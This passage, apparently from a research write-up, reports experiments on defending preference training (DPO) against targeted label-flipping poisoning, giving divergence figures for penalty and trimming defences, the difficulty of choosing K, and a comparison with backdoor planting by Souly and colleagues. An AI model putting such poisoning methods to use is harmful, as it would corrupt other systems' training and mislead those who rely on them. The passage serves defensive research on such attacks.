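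Smaller experiments covered three datasets, with 6,000 comparisons each and between 5% and 30% of the labels flipped by the targeted attack. They used only two candidate answers per prompt, so their figures aren't comparable with those above. On Anthropic's helpful-harmless data with 30% flipped, the divergence was 0.120 for DPO, 0.072 with the penalty alone and 0.071 with both the penalty and trimming. With 5% flipped, it was 0.015 for DPO and 0.039 for both penalised versions, so the defence did more harm than the attack. The attack was also much less accurate at 5%, which suggests that reversing a whole policy takes many flips. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, planted backdoors with a nearly constant number of documents.

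K is also difficult to choose. The researchers fixed the true flip rate at 20% and chose K by comparing each result with the clean policy, which a real defender wouldn't have. Even then, only 15 of 36 choices were high enough for the guarantee to apply.

They also tested a small neural network on the same kind of fixed features. With 30% of labels flipped by a targeted attack, DPO had a divergence of 0.213. Trimming alone raised it to 0.297, the penalty alone lowered it to 0.141, and the two together lowered it to 0.115. The guarantee doesn't extend to this network, because the effect of a flipped label changes as the network's weights change. Recalculating the possible shifts every 500 steps reduced the divergence further, to 0.106.
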